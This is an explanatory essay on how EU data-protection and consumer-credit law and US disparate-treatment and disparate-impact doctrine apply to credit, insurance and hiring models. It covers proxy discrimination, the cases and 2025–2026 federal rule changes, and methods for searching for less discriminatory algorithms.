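The directive may change little for insurers even if the Council adopts it. In 2011 the European Commission said that insurers could keep using age and disability under its proposal, because proportionate differences in treatment based on a sound assessment of risk would not count as discrimination.

### Special-category data in a scoring table

Article 9 of the GDPR restricts the processing of special-category data even if the firm treats nobody worse as a result. Suppose a lender's table has columns for income, missed payments, postcode, age, sex, ethnic origin, health and trade union membership. The last three are special-category data, and the lender may not process them unless an exception applies. The others are ordinary personal data, which the lender may process only if it has one of the usual legal grounds, such as needing them to make a contract,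 and only as far as necessary.

Equality law and the GDPR forbid different things. Equality law stops a lender from lowering a score because of the applicant's sex, which the GDPR does not specially protect. Article 9 of the GDPR covers trade union membership, but no equality directive does. Health can be a lawful factor in the price of life insurance, though the insurer still needs an exception to Article 9 to ask about it.

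The main exceptions to the GDPR's Article 9 ban on processing sensitive data are explicit consent and national or EU laws that serve a substantial public interest. Consent is a weak legal basis for a lender because people must give it freely, and applicants have little real choice if refusing to answer means no loan. The CJEU has also extended Article 9 to data that reveal a sensitive fact indirectly, so a dataset may still fall under the ban after the obvious columns are deleted.

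Article 22 of the GDPR also gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

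The conditions are stricter for special-category data. A fully automated decision may use such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both cases require safeguards. A bank might therefore be able to automate a loan decision because the contract requires it, but it could not use health data on that basis.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

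Many lenders buy their scores from a credit agency. The agency can then argue that it decides nothing, and the lender may not know how the agency calculated the score. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) dealt with this arrangement. A bank had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also said that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, she appealed, and the court in Wiesbaden referred the question to the CJEU.

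The CJEU held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. SCHUFA's scoring was plainly profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision, because the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank generally could not.

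An agency in this position may produce scores only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies, and the stricter rule on special-category data binds it directly. But Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the ruling treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks' reliance on it. If a lender gives real weight to other evidence and often approves people with poor scores, the same score might not be a decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU added that people are entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must submit the disputed information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

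### Consumer credit since November 2026

The Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) closes part of the gap that the equality directives leave in lending. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" products, but not mortgages.

Article 6 forbids conditions for granting credit that discriminate against people legally resident in the EU because of their nationality, their place of residence or any ground in Article 21 of the Charter. Those grounds include age, disability, religion, sexual orientation and language. They also include property, which lenders need to consider, so the directive allows different conditions where objective criteria justify them. It is unsettled whether a statistical link between age and default counts as such a criterion. A lender with a well-validated model can reasonably argue that it does, but the argument is weaker if the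 lender uses group statistics instead of information about the applicant's own finances, as happened in Finland.

Article 18(3) restricts inputs more directly. It requires lenders to assess creditworthiness from relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and it bars them from using special-category data. Unlike the GDPR, the article has no exception for consent, so a lender may not score health or ethnic origin even if the applicant agrees. Lenders also may not use social networks as an external source, so they cannot score people on their posts or friends. The article does not cover age or sex.

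The directive also bars insurers from using a customer's cancer diagnosis for insurance sold with a loan once a set period has passed since the end of treatment. Each member state sets the period, which may not exceed 15 years.

States had until 20 November 2025 to pass the necessary laws, and had to apply them from 20 November 2026. France adopted its ordinance in September 2025. A directive binds states, not private lenders, so if a state is late, a borrower generally cannot rely on Article 6 or 18 against a bank. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

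### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The AI Act classes some credit, hiring and insurance models as "high-risk" and regulates how firms build and run them, but it does not ban any of these attributes from the models. In credit, the high-risk class covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud. In insurance, it covers systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not in car or home insurance. In employment, it covers systems that target job advertisements, filter applications, evaluate candidates or are used for decisions on promotion and dismissal.

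Under the EU AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, document their systems and design them so that people can oversee them. It is disputed whether a traditional scorecard built with logistic regression counts as an AI system under the Act.

These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them and widened the legal ground for using special-category data to correct bias. It entered into force on 27 July, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 and explains that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. A bank could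 therefore keep using a credit model from 2026 for years without meeting the new requirements, although it is uncertain how far it could retrain the model on new data before the change counted as substantial. The equality directives, the GDPR and national consumer credit laws still apply to that model.

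## The view that only deliberate proxies are unlawful

A ban on using race or sex as an input leaves open whether a firm may use postcode, schooling or any other neutral feature that carries some of the same information. On the most permissive view, a firm may use any such feature unless someone chose or applied it in order to advantage or disadvantage a protected group, so only deliberate proxies are unlawful. The US federal government has taken this view for credit since 2025. In hiring, it has moved as far towards this view as the statute allows, and arguably further.

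### The case for looking only at reasons

On this view, discrimination depends on why someone acts. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel wrote in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment but "has never guaranteed equal outcomes". A lender that rejects a man for missed payments treats him like anyone else who missed them, even if missed payments are more common in his ethnic group. The lender also did not create the differences in income and wealth behind that pattern. Justice Clarence Thomas has complained that supporters of disparate impact blame institutions for "disparities that exist outside of" them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law and part of credit law, quotes him in its *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and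 “Unfair Discrimination” Claims*.

Many defenders add that liability for effects has no natural limit. Alison Somin, a lawyer whom the FTC also cites, wrote that "just about everything has a disparate impact". The law professor Gail Heriot has offered $10,000 to charity if anyone can show her a real hiring criterion that has no disparate impact on any group, and she has not yet had to pay. The argument is especially strong for models, because very few columns in a table of hundreds will have the same distribution in every group. If correlation with a protected attribute were enough to make a feature unlawful, a regulator could object to almost any feature.

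The most pointed argument is that liability for effects leads firms to do what the law forbids. A firm liable for disparities will look at the race of the people it accepts and adjust its decisions until the disparities seem small enough to avoid liability. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009) that disparate-impact rules "place a racial thumb on the scales". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, makes the same argument in the agency's announcement of its policy, calling disparate-impact claims "nearly impossible to square with our colorblind Constitution".

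This last argument depends on how firms behave, and there is little evidence about lenders. A disparity alone does not make a firm liable, since the firm can defend itself by justifying the practice that caused it. Somin replies that this defence is so uncertain that cautious employers act as if they did not have it. But when the CFPB relied on the argument in its 2026 rule on credit, critics pointed out that the agency gave no examples of lenders balancing their approvals by race. They also noted that giving one applicant a loan, unlike giving one a university place, does not usually deprive another applicant of one.

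### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The legal test comes from a dispute over a Massachusetts law that ranked every veteran who passed a civil service exam above every non-veteran. Helen Feeney, who had never served, took an exam in 1973 and was ranked behind 12 male veterans, 11 of whom had lower scores. More than 98% of the state's veterans were men, largely because the armed forces had long restricted the recruitment of women. The legislature obviously knew that the preference would mostly help men.

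In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld the veterans' preference by seven votes to two. Justice Stewart wrote that a discriminatory purpose requires more than awareness of the consequences. The legislature must have chosen or reaffirmed the policy at least partly "because of", and not merely "in spite of", its adverse effects on women. The preference also disadvantaged many men who had not served, so it was hard to see as a pretext for favouring men. Justice Marshall dissented and would have required the state to prove that sex played no part, because the effect on women was so severe and predictable.

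Stewart added a qualification in a footnote. When harm to a group is practically inevitable, a court may infer that the decision-maker wanted it. But the inference is only "a working tool" and is not proof. Massachusetts could rebut it with a long and credible history of rewarding military service.

*Feeney* interprets the Constitution, which binds governments, not private lenders, but courts use much the same idea of purpose in disparate-treatment claims under the civil rights statutes. The Supreme Court applied it to a proxy in *Hazen Paper v Biggins* (1993). The company fired Walter Biggins when he was 62, a few weeks before he would have reached the ten years of service needed to secure his pension. He argued that this was age discrimination, because people close to a pension tend to be old.

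The Court unanimously held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not in itself age discrimination, because age and years of service are distinct. A 35-year-old may have spent a whole career at one company, while a 60-year-old may have joined last year. Such a firing would still break the federal statute on pensions. The Court also left open the possibility that an employer violates the age discrimination statute if it targets people near their pensions because it assumes they are old, using pension status as a stand-in for age.

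The employer in that second case need not dislike older workers. It might sincerely want energetic staff and see pension status as a convenient way to find them. A deliberate proxy therefore requires an intention to sort people by the attribute, but not hostility. The Los Angeles water department in *Manhart* was not hostile to women either.

### The federal position since 2025

Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed on 23 April 2025, commits the government to eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directs agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. An executive order cannot amend a statute, so the effect on lenders and employers depended on what each agency did next.

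In July 2025 the Justice Department sent all federal agencies a memo on what it considers unlawful discrimination by recipients of federal money, including universities and government contractors. The department treated the use of a neutral criterion as "unlawful proxy discrimination" if someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people by a protected characteristic. *DOJ Defines "Unlawful Discrimination" For Federal Funding Recipients*, a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, lists assessing a job applicant's "cultural competence" among the department's examples.

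The CFPB used almost the same wording when it amended Regulation B in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July. Under the old comment 6(a)-2, lenders could be liable for a practice with a disparate impact unless it met a legitimate business need that they could not reasonably meet as well by less disparate means. The new comment permits neutral criteria except for proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" on the basis of a protected characteristic.

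The CFPB's main defense of the change is the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under other civil rights statutes, relying heavily on words in them about results. Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a person's status as an employee, and the Fair Housing Act covers conduct that would "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute has no such wording and forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" the listed attributes. The CFPB reads this phrase as referring to the lender's reasons.

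Opponents reply that Congress passed the credit statute three years after *Griggs*, where the Court had used "on the basis of" in discussing liability for effects. When Congress added race to the statute in 1976, a Senate committee reported that courts and agencies were "free to look at the effects of a creditor's practices". The Federal Reserve, which then administered Regulation B, relied on that report and its House counterpart when it adopted an effects test in 1977. The CFPB does not dispute what the committees wrote, but answers that their reports are not law and cannot add words that Congress left out of the statute.

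The best textual argument against the CFPB comes from the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans. This section bars discrimination "because of" race and other attributes and doesn't mention results, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB distinguishes this section from the credit statute by pointing to a nearby exemption for property appraisers who consider neutral factors, which would be pointless if the section covered only intentional discrimination. The credit statute's exemptions, such as the one for statistically sound scoring by age, excuse only conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment. The statutes do differ in this way, but the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption long after it wrote the original ban.

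Lower courts have mostly sided with opponents of this view without closely examining the credit statute's text. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that the statute allows disparate-impact claims, though the Supreme Court vacated one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding the question.

Many commenters on the rule warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that neutral policies remain unlawful if lenders use them as proxies or pretexts, and that liability for a policy's effects could discourage AI models that would widen access to credit. It declined to clarify whether lenders may keep estimating applicants' race to check for compliance. It also left the courts to decide whether a statistical disparity alone can prove disparate treatment.

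Hiring is harder for the government because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and no agency can repeal it. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June 2026 instead narrows what a claimant can win. It concludes that liability for effects is constitutional only as a way to "smoke out" probable intentional discrimination, and it therefore sets three limits:

- **Business necessity.** An employer need only show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. The office presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job.
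- **Causation.** A claimant must identify the particular practice and prove that it caused the disparity.
- **Alternatives.** A claimant must offer another practice that has less disparate impact and works equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the claimant loses.

A hiring model that predicts job performance even modestly would easily satisfy the first limit. A rejected applicant would struggle to meet the second and third, having no access to the model and no means of training a rival one. The Office of Legal Counsel also strains the word "necessity" by reading it as roughly "useful", since the statute requires a practice to be both related to the job and consistent with business necessity. In *Griggs*, the employer lost even though, as the office acknowledges, the lower courts had found no discriminatory intent. The office answers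 that the facts, which included segregated jobs, showed a serious risk of such intent.

The opinion guides the executive branch, including the EEOC, but does not bind the courts, so applicants can still sue under the older, broader reading of Title VII. It does not cover the statute on age discrimination. Three days later the office issued a second opinion, agreeing with the CFPB that the credit statute prohibits only intentional discrimination.

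In August 2026 the FTC voted 2–0 to stop bringing any disparate-impact claims. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, describes the vote as bringing the FTC into line with other federal agencies. The FTC had brought such claims mostly against car dealers accused of charging Black and Latino customers more. It will still bring disparate-treatment claims against lenders, and says it can "look behind the curtain" of a supposedly neutral policy. In a case against the dealer Asbury Automotive, the commissioners agreed to drop the credit discrimination claim because they lacked evidence of disparate treatment and could have proceeded only on disparate impact.

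### A postcode that nobody chose

Suppose the invented lender with postcodes U and V approves everyone whose estimated risk of default is below 10%. A developer fed several hundred columns into the training program, and postcode turned out to be the only useful one. The unaware model estimates the risk at 6% in U and 11% in V, so the lender approves everyone in U and nobody in V. As a result, 80% of group A and 20% of group B get a loan.

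Any intent behind this result has to come from a person. If a manager suggested postcode to keep members of group B out, the lender is liable even though postcode does predict default. The lender is also liable if the manager had no ill will but believed that members of B were bad risks and wanted a lawful-looking way to act on that belief, as in the second case in *Hazen Paper*. If the developer included every column available, nobody intended the result and the model is lawful under the CFPB's rule.

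Now suppose that an analyst reports the gap between 80% and 20%, and the lender keeps the model. Under *Feeney*, reaffirming a policy counts as much as adopting it, but knowing that a policy will have an effect is not the same as intending that effect. The lender can say that it kept postcode because residents of V default more often within each group, and in spite of the effect on B. Unless other evidence contradicts this, the lender will probably win.

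The lender's position is weaker if the analyst also finds a model without postcode that predicts default just as well, costs no more and approves far more members of B. If the lender refuses to switch, it needs some other reason for preferring the old model. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can support a strong inference of intent. Knowingly keeping a strong proxy can therefore be good evidence of intent when the proxy has no business value, although it is not itself intent.

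The case is harder if the analyst finds that much of postcode's weight is a proxy effect. The lender then knows that postcode is valuable partly because it reveals who belongs to group B. If it keeps postcode for the accuracy, it could be acting because of the group or because of the defaults. *Hazen Paper* favours the first reading if somebody at the firm actually uses postcode as a stand-in for the group, and *Feeney* favours the second if the firm merely accepts the proxy effect as a by-product. No Supreme Court decision settles how this distinction applies to a trained model, and in practice the result might depend on how an employee worded an email.

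The legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz think the focus on intent misses the main danger. Their paper *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (2020) defines proxy discrimination as the use of a neutral feature that helps a firm at least partly because it correlates with a protected attribute. In the past this usually required a person who knew about the correlation, as when lenders drew red lines around Black neighbourhoods. A model can now find and use the correlation without anyone knowing.

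Prince and Schwarcz argue that models will routinely use proxies, without anyone intending it, when a protected attribute predicts the outcome and the model has no more direct measure of whatever makes it predictive. For example, an insurer might be barred from using genetic information but have data on web browsing. Its model may learn that people who read about a particular inherited disease make more claims. The insurer would then be pricing genetic risk indirectly, perhaps without anyone there knowing that the disease is inherited. Like Hellman, they doubt that removing the obvious proxies would help much.

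Defenders of the intent test can reasonably reply that Prince and Schwarcz are arguing for liability without fault, since they classify unintentional proxy discrimination as a type of disparate impact. The law often treats the same result differently depending on what someone meant to do. Intent matters especially here because a finding of discrimination damages a firm's reputation. The FTC objects that disparate-impact claims are as serious as an accusation of racism but lack evidence of the motive. The size of the problem is also uncertain, since reconstructing the excluded attribute was not the main source of the unequal effects that Fuster and colleagues studied.

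This reply justifies treating the unwitting firm more leniently, but not leaving the practice in place. If a ban on using genetic information exists to stop insurers charging people for their genes, it shouldn't matter whether an underwriter or an optimisation routine found the link, because the customer's premium is just as high. The intent test also gives firms a reason not to measure their models' effects, since a lender that investigates and keeps its model creates evidence against itself, while one that never checks leaves no record that it knew.

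### Neutral features chosen to help

The CFPB's comment and the Justice Department's memo both cover features meant to advantage a group as well as those meant to disadvantage one. Most of the memo's examples of proxies concern diversity programmes. The examples include cultural competence and recruitment in particular areas because of their racial composition. On this account, an employer uses a deliberate proxy whether it recruits in V to get more staff from group B or avoids V to get fewer.

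This symmetry follows from the principle that only reasons matter, but it is awkward for models, because a lender may lawfully keep postcode in spite of its effect on B but might break the law by removing it because of that effect. The Office of Legal Counsel states that even race-neutral actions are intentional discrimination when their purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites, among other authorities, Justice Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal in 2024 to hear a challenge to a selective school's new admissions policy. That refusal left in place an appeals court decision upholding the policy, so the law is less clear than the office suggests.

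The office's position also conflicts with its own third limit. An employer that refuses an equally effective practice with less disparate impact invites an inference of discrimination. But if it adopts the practice to reduce the disparity, it has acted for a racial reason. An employer could try to avoid this problem by citing some other advantage of the new practice, but that would discourage employers from being candid about their reasons.

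### The lawsuits against the credit rule

Two groups of plaintiffs are asking federal courts to set aside the CFPB's rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) filed the first suit in the District of Columbia on 27 May, with the non-profit Rise Economy and two firms, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders with fair lending compliance. According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), they argue that the rule is arbitrary, contrary to the statute, beyond the CFPB's powers and adopted without following the required procedures. They also argue that the rule is invalid because Russell Vought, the CFPB's acting director, holds the post unlawfully. A court that accepts this last argument could set the rule aside without ruling on disparate impact.

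According to the complaint, quoted in Multifamily Dive, Congress acted "to eradicate credit discrimination against groups of people", including women and Black Americans. The National Fair Housing Alliance also objects that the CFPB allowed only 30 days for comments, over Thanksgiving, and then made no substantive changes. The Alliance used four language models to analyse the comments and found that 96% of the unique ones opposed removing disparate impact. The CFPB replies that people had enough time, since they submitted about 64,500 comments, and that policy objections cannot override the text of the statute.

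The National Urban League's suit of 29 October is before the federal court in the District of Massachusetts. As Rouzer explains, it challenges the end of disparate impact, the rule's limits on special purpose credit programmes and its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying. The plaintiffs' lawyers stress that credit discrimination can now be disguised in products that use AI, where intent is hardest to prove.

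Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026), a post on a law firm's blog, predicts that the courts in Washington would probably allow disparate-impact claims if they reached the question, but that the Supreme Court might well not. It suggests that the administration may have wanted a lawsuit for this reason. The prediction about the Washington courts is uncertain, because the appeals court there has already noted that the credit statute has no language about effects.

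By early December 2026, neither case had a reported ruling on the merits, and the rule remained in force. The courts will not have to defer to the CFPB's interpretation, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024. Even so, a victory for the plaintiffs may do little for borrowers whom lenders reject in the meantime, because the credit statute protects lenders that follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down.

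## The view that neutral features must answer for their effects

On the opposing view, firms are responsible for the effects of their practices as well as their reasons for adopting them. If a neutral feature disadvantages a protected group much more than others, the firm must justify using it, even if nobody intended the result. In US law this is called disparate impact liability. Employers and mortgage lenders still face it under federal statutes, and several states apply it to automated decisions.

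The practical argument for this view is that intent is hard to prove. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection, and managers rarely write down a wish to exclude anyone. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v Inclusive Communities Project* (2015) that disparate-impact claims help counteract "unconscious prejudices and disguised animus". With a trained model, there may be no intent at all, because the training program sets the weights, and these may lower an applicant's score for a gap in employment that no manager thought about.

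Supporters also argue that a barrier that serves no purpose is worth removing no matter who put it there, and that firms look for such barriers only if they might be held responsible for them. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a July 2026 statement in which former EEOC leaders call disparate-impact protections "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers check automated systems for unjustified barriers.

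Almost every feature has some disparate impact, as critics say, so a lot depends on how strong a justification the law requires. Congress and the courts have changed that requirement more than once.

### Griggs and the three steps

Before 1965, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers at its Dan River plant in North Carolina only in the labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in any other department. On the day Title VII took effect, the company began requiring new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests in addition to having a high school diploma. According to the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

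In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Duke Power. The company had never studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted performance, and white employees hired earlier without diplomas were still doing their jobs well. Chief Justice Burger wrote that Congress had aimed Title VII at "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation". An employer could keep a requirement that excluded Black workers only if it was related to the job.

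The Court made these cases harder to win in *Wards Cove v Atonio* (1989), which left workers with the burden of proving that a practice lacked a business justification. Congress reversed that part of the decision in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote three steps into Title VII:

1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
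3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that an alternative practice would serve the employer's needs with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

Under an exception in the Act, a worker who shows that the elements of a decision-making process cannot be separated for analysis may challenge the whole process as one practice. A rejected applicant might therefore be able to challenge a hiring model made of several hundred decision trees without identifying the feature responsible. However, an employer could reply that its engineers can separate the elements by removing features one at a time and retraining the model.

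The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a similar test for the Fair Housing Act by regulation in 2013. HUD (2023) reinstated it after a federal court blocked the first Trump administration's narrower version. The defendant must show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest, which need not concern a job.

### Causation in Inclusive Communities

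*Inclusive Communities* concerned tax credits for building low-income housing. The Texas housing department had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed homes in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white. A Dallas non-profit that helps low-income families find homes argued that this pattern kept Black tenants out of the white suburbs.

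The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, but it added safeguards for defendants. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) describes their purpose as preventing "abusive" cases. The most important is what Kennedy called a "robust causality requirement", which means a plaintiff cannot rely on a racial imbalance alone and must point to a policy that causes it. Kennedy worried that defendants would otherwise be held liable for disparities they had not created, and might adopt racial quotas to avoid being sued. In his view, the law should remove only barriers that are "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary", a phrase from *Griggs*.

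After the case returned to the trial court, the judge applied this requirement and dismissed the claim in 2016 because the non-profit had not identified a specific policy that caused the pattern. The department had exercised discretion over many applications, and the non-profit could not isolate the effect of that discretion from the other factors that determine where developers propose to build.

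A model may be easier to challenge than the Texas department, because it applies the same rule to everyone and an auditor can rerun it with one feature changed. But getting access to the model is difficult, because a plaintiff usually has to plead a plausible case before a court will order the firm to hand over its model and data.

### The postcode table in court

Suppose the hypothetical lender makes mortgages and a member of group B sues under the Fair Housing Act. With its cut-off at a 10% risk of default, the lender approves everyone in U (predicted risk 6%) and nobody in V (11%). It therefore approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B, a ratio of 0.25, which is far below the 0.8 benchmark of the four-fifths rule. That rule comes from federal guidelines on hiring, and no statute sets a threshold for lending, though lenders often calculate the same ratio. Courts also ask whether chance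 could explain the gap, which is about 19 standard deviations here, and they often treat two or three as significant.

Segregation, not the lender's model, put most members of B in V. The lender would argue this in its defence, but it probably would not defeat the claim. If the lender dropped postcode and had no other information, it would predict the overall default rate of 8.5% for everyone and approve them all. Its use of postcode with a 10% cut-off therefore causes the gap in approvals.

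The lender then has to justify using postcode. Default rates do differ between postcodes, even within each group, and avoiding losses is a legitimate interest. The outcome depends on whether predictive power is enough to justify using a feature, and on whether the applicant can identify a less discriminatory alternative.

### Whether accuracy is a business necessity

Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that most discriminatory models would pass Title VII's job-relatedness test. An employer can say that a model is job-related if it predicts reasonably well an outcome that matters to the job. Such a model can still reproduce past discrimination, because the data that define success may reflect it. For example, if supervisors have rated women unfairly, a model that accurately predicts their ratings will repeat the unfairness.

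Barocas and Selbst thought that the better a model's predictions, the harder it would be to challenge under existing law. The June 2026 Office of Legal Counsel opinion would make such challenges even harder by presuming that many selection methods are job-related.

The law professor Pauline Kim argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017) that courts need not accept a model's correlation with its target as a sufficient defence. Nearly every trained model has such a correlation, so an employer that could rely on it alone would have nothing to prove. Kim would require the employer to show that the model is statistically valid and that flaws in its data or construction do not bias the results. In *Incomprehensible Discrimination* (2017), James Grimmelmann and Daniel Westreich went further and argued that an employer should have to explain why its model's scores are related to job performance.

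Kim's reply fits *Griggs* better than a bare accuracy test does. In that case the Court wanted evidence about the work itself, and the phrase "for the position in question" in the 1991 Act supports the same requirement. A model that predicts which recruits a biased manager will like gives little evidence of who can do the job. Grimmelmann and Westreich's requirement is harder to defend, since an employer may have good evidence that a feature works without knowing why.

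Credit is a somewhat easier case for the firm because a missed payment is a more objective outcome than a supervisor's rating. But the lender sees repayment only among people it approved. If it has rejected everyone in V for years, its estimate of their default rate may be out of date or based on other lenders' customers. Postcode is also predictive partly because it is a proxy for membership in group B. The lender still passes under Barocas and Selbst's reading of current law, but under Kim's approach a court could ask it to separate what postcode reveals about risk from what it reveals about group membership.

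### What counts as an alternative

Once the firm has justified its model, the plaintiff needs a less discriminatory alternative. Suppose that each loan the lender makes earns $100 if the borrower repays and loses $900 if the borrower defaults, so that it breaks even at a 10% risk. Suppose also that records of rent payments divide the 500 applicants in V into two equal halves, with default rates of 8% and 14%, and that each half contains 50 members of A and 200 of B. The lender could then choose between three policies:

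| Policy | A approved | B approved | Ratio | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve U only | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | $20,000 |
| Approve everyone | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | $15,000 |
| Approve U and the better half of V | 90% | 60% | 0.67 | $25,000, before the cost of the records |

Approving everyone removes the gap but costs the lender a quarter of its profit, so few courts would consider it an alternative that serves the same purpose. Using rent records is far more promising. The ratio is still below 0.8, but an alternative only has to reduce the disparity, not eliminate it. If the records cost $10 each for the 500 applicants in V, the lender's profit is the same as before. At $12 each, profit falls to $19,000, and the result depends on how much profit the law requires the lender to give up.

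Regulators differ on how effective a less discriminatory alternative must be. According to *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), HUD refused to require that an alternative in housing be "equally effective", because the practices covered by the Fair Housing Act vary widely and are often hard to quantify. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which supervises the large government-backed mortgage companies, suggested that an alternative need only be comparably effective and might involve some minimal cost. Federal credit regulators have used several phrases, including "approximately equally effective" and "equally effective".

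The CFPB once expected lenders to accept real costs. When it acted against the car finance arms of Honda and Toyota for letting dealers mark up interest rates, it named three alternative policies in each case, all of which would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue. Both cases settled, so no court tested whether the alternatives met the legal standard, and the CFPB abandoned the approach in its 2026 rule.

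### Searching for a better model

Rent records are new information, but a firm can sometimes reduce a disparity without adding information. Training often produces many models with nearly the same accuracy that make different mistakes about different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that firms should therefore have to search for a less discriminatory model before they deploy one. A rejected applicant can't run this search without the firm's data, while the firm already trains many candidate models as part of its normal work.

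In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (2024), Talia Gillis, Vitaly Meursault and Berk Ustun developed a method that can determine whether a less discriminatory linear model exists. It searches for the linear model with the smallest disparity, such as the largest gap between groups in how often the model turns away people who would have repaid, while keeping error rates within limits set by the lender. The method either returns a less discriminatory model, which a plaintiff can present in court, or certifies that none exists.

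Tests of the method on real consumer finance datasets showed that ordinary training can leave a lender with more disparity than its business needs require. The certificate is unusually strong evidence, but it covers only linear models with the chosen features, measured on the data provided. A lender that receives one may still find a better model by using boosted trees or adding rent records.

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, doubt that a formula alone can define a less discriminatory alternative. A model fitted too closely to a lender's past records can look both fairer and more accurate, then lose that advantage with new applicants. A fair comparison therefore needs held-out data (records not used in training). They conclude that the legal test must also depend on what it was reasonable for the firm to do. They find mathematical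 and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for alternatives, but describe these limits as "weak" in a formal sense. The limits therefore do little to justify not searching at all.

The size of a disparity also doesn't fully show who benefits. The hypothetical lender could raise its ratio by rejecting some members of A in U, without making any more loans to B. A sensible definition would depend on whether an alternative leaves anybody better off.

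More recent papers address when a firm can stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) considers a developer who repeatedly retrains a model with different random choices. Its method estimates an upper limit, with high probability, on the improvement that further retraining would bring. A developer could show a court this limit as evidence of a sufficient search, although it applies only to the training procedure the developer chose to repeat. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls a search within one type of model "vertical" and proposes adding a "horizontal" search across types, with mortgage lending as its example.

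*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) addresses the problem that lenders do not know how rejected applicants would have behaved. It offers a statistical test of whether any alternative is at least as accurate for both groups, at least as fair, and strictly better in one of these respects. The test starts by assuming that no such alternative exists, so sparse data will tend to favour the firm. Its definition of a better alternative is also stricter than the law's, since a court could accept one that is slightly less accurate for one group.

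Some lenders already run such searches. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an interview study, found that many participants would look for an alternative if their firm's tests showed a disparate impact, but their methods varied greatly. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. Participants blamed regulators for some of the variation in testing, and one complained that regulators still offered no "concrete, crispy, guidance". The interviews show what a well-resourced lender can do, but not how common thorough searches are.

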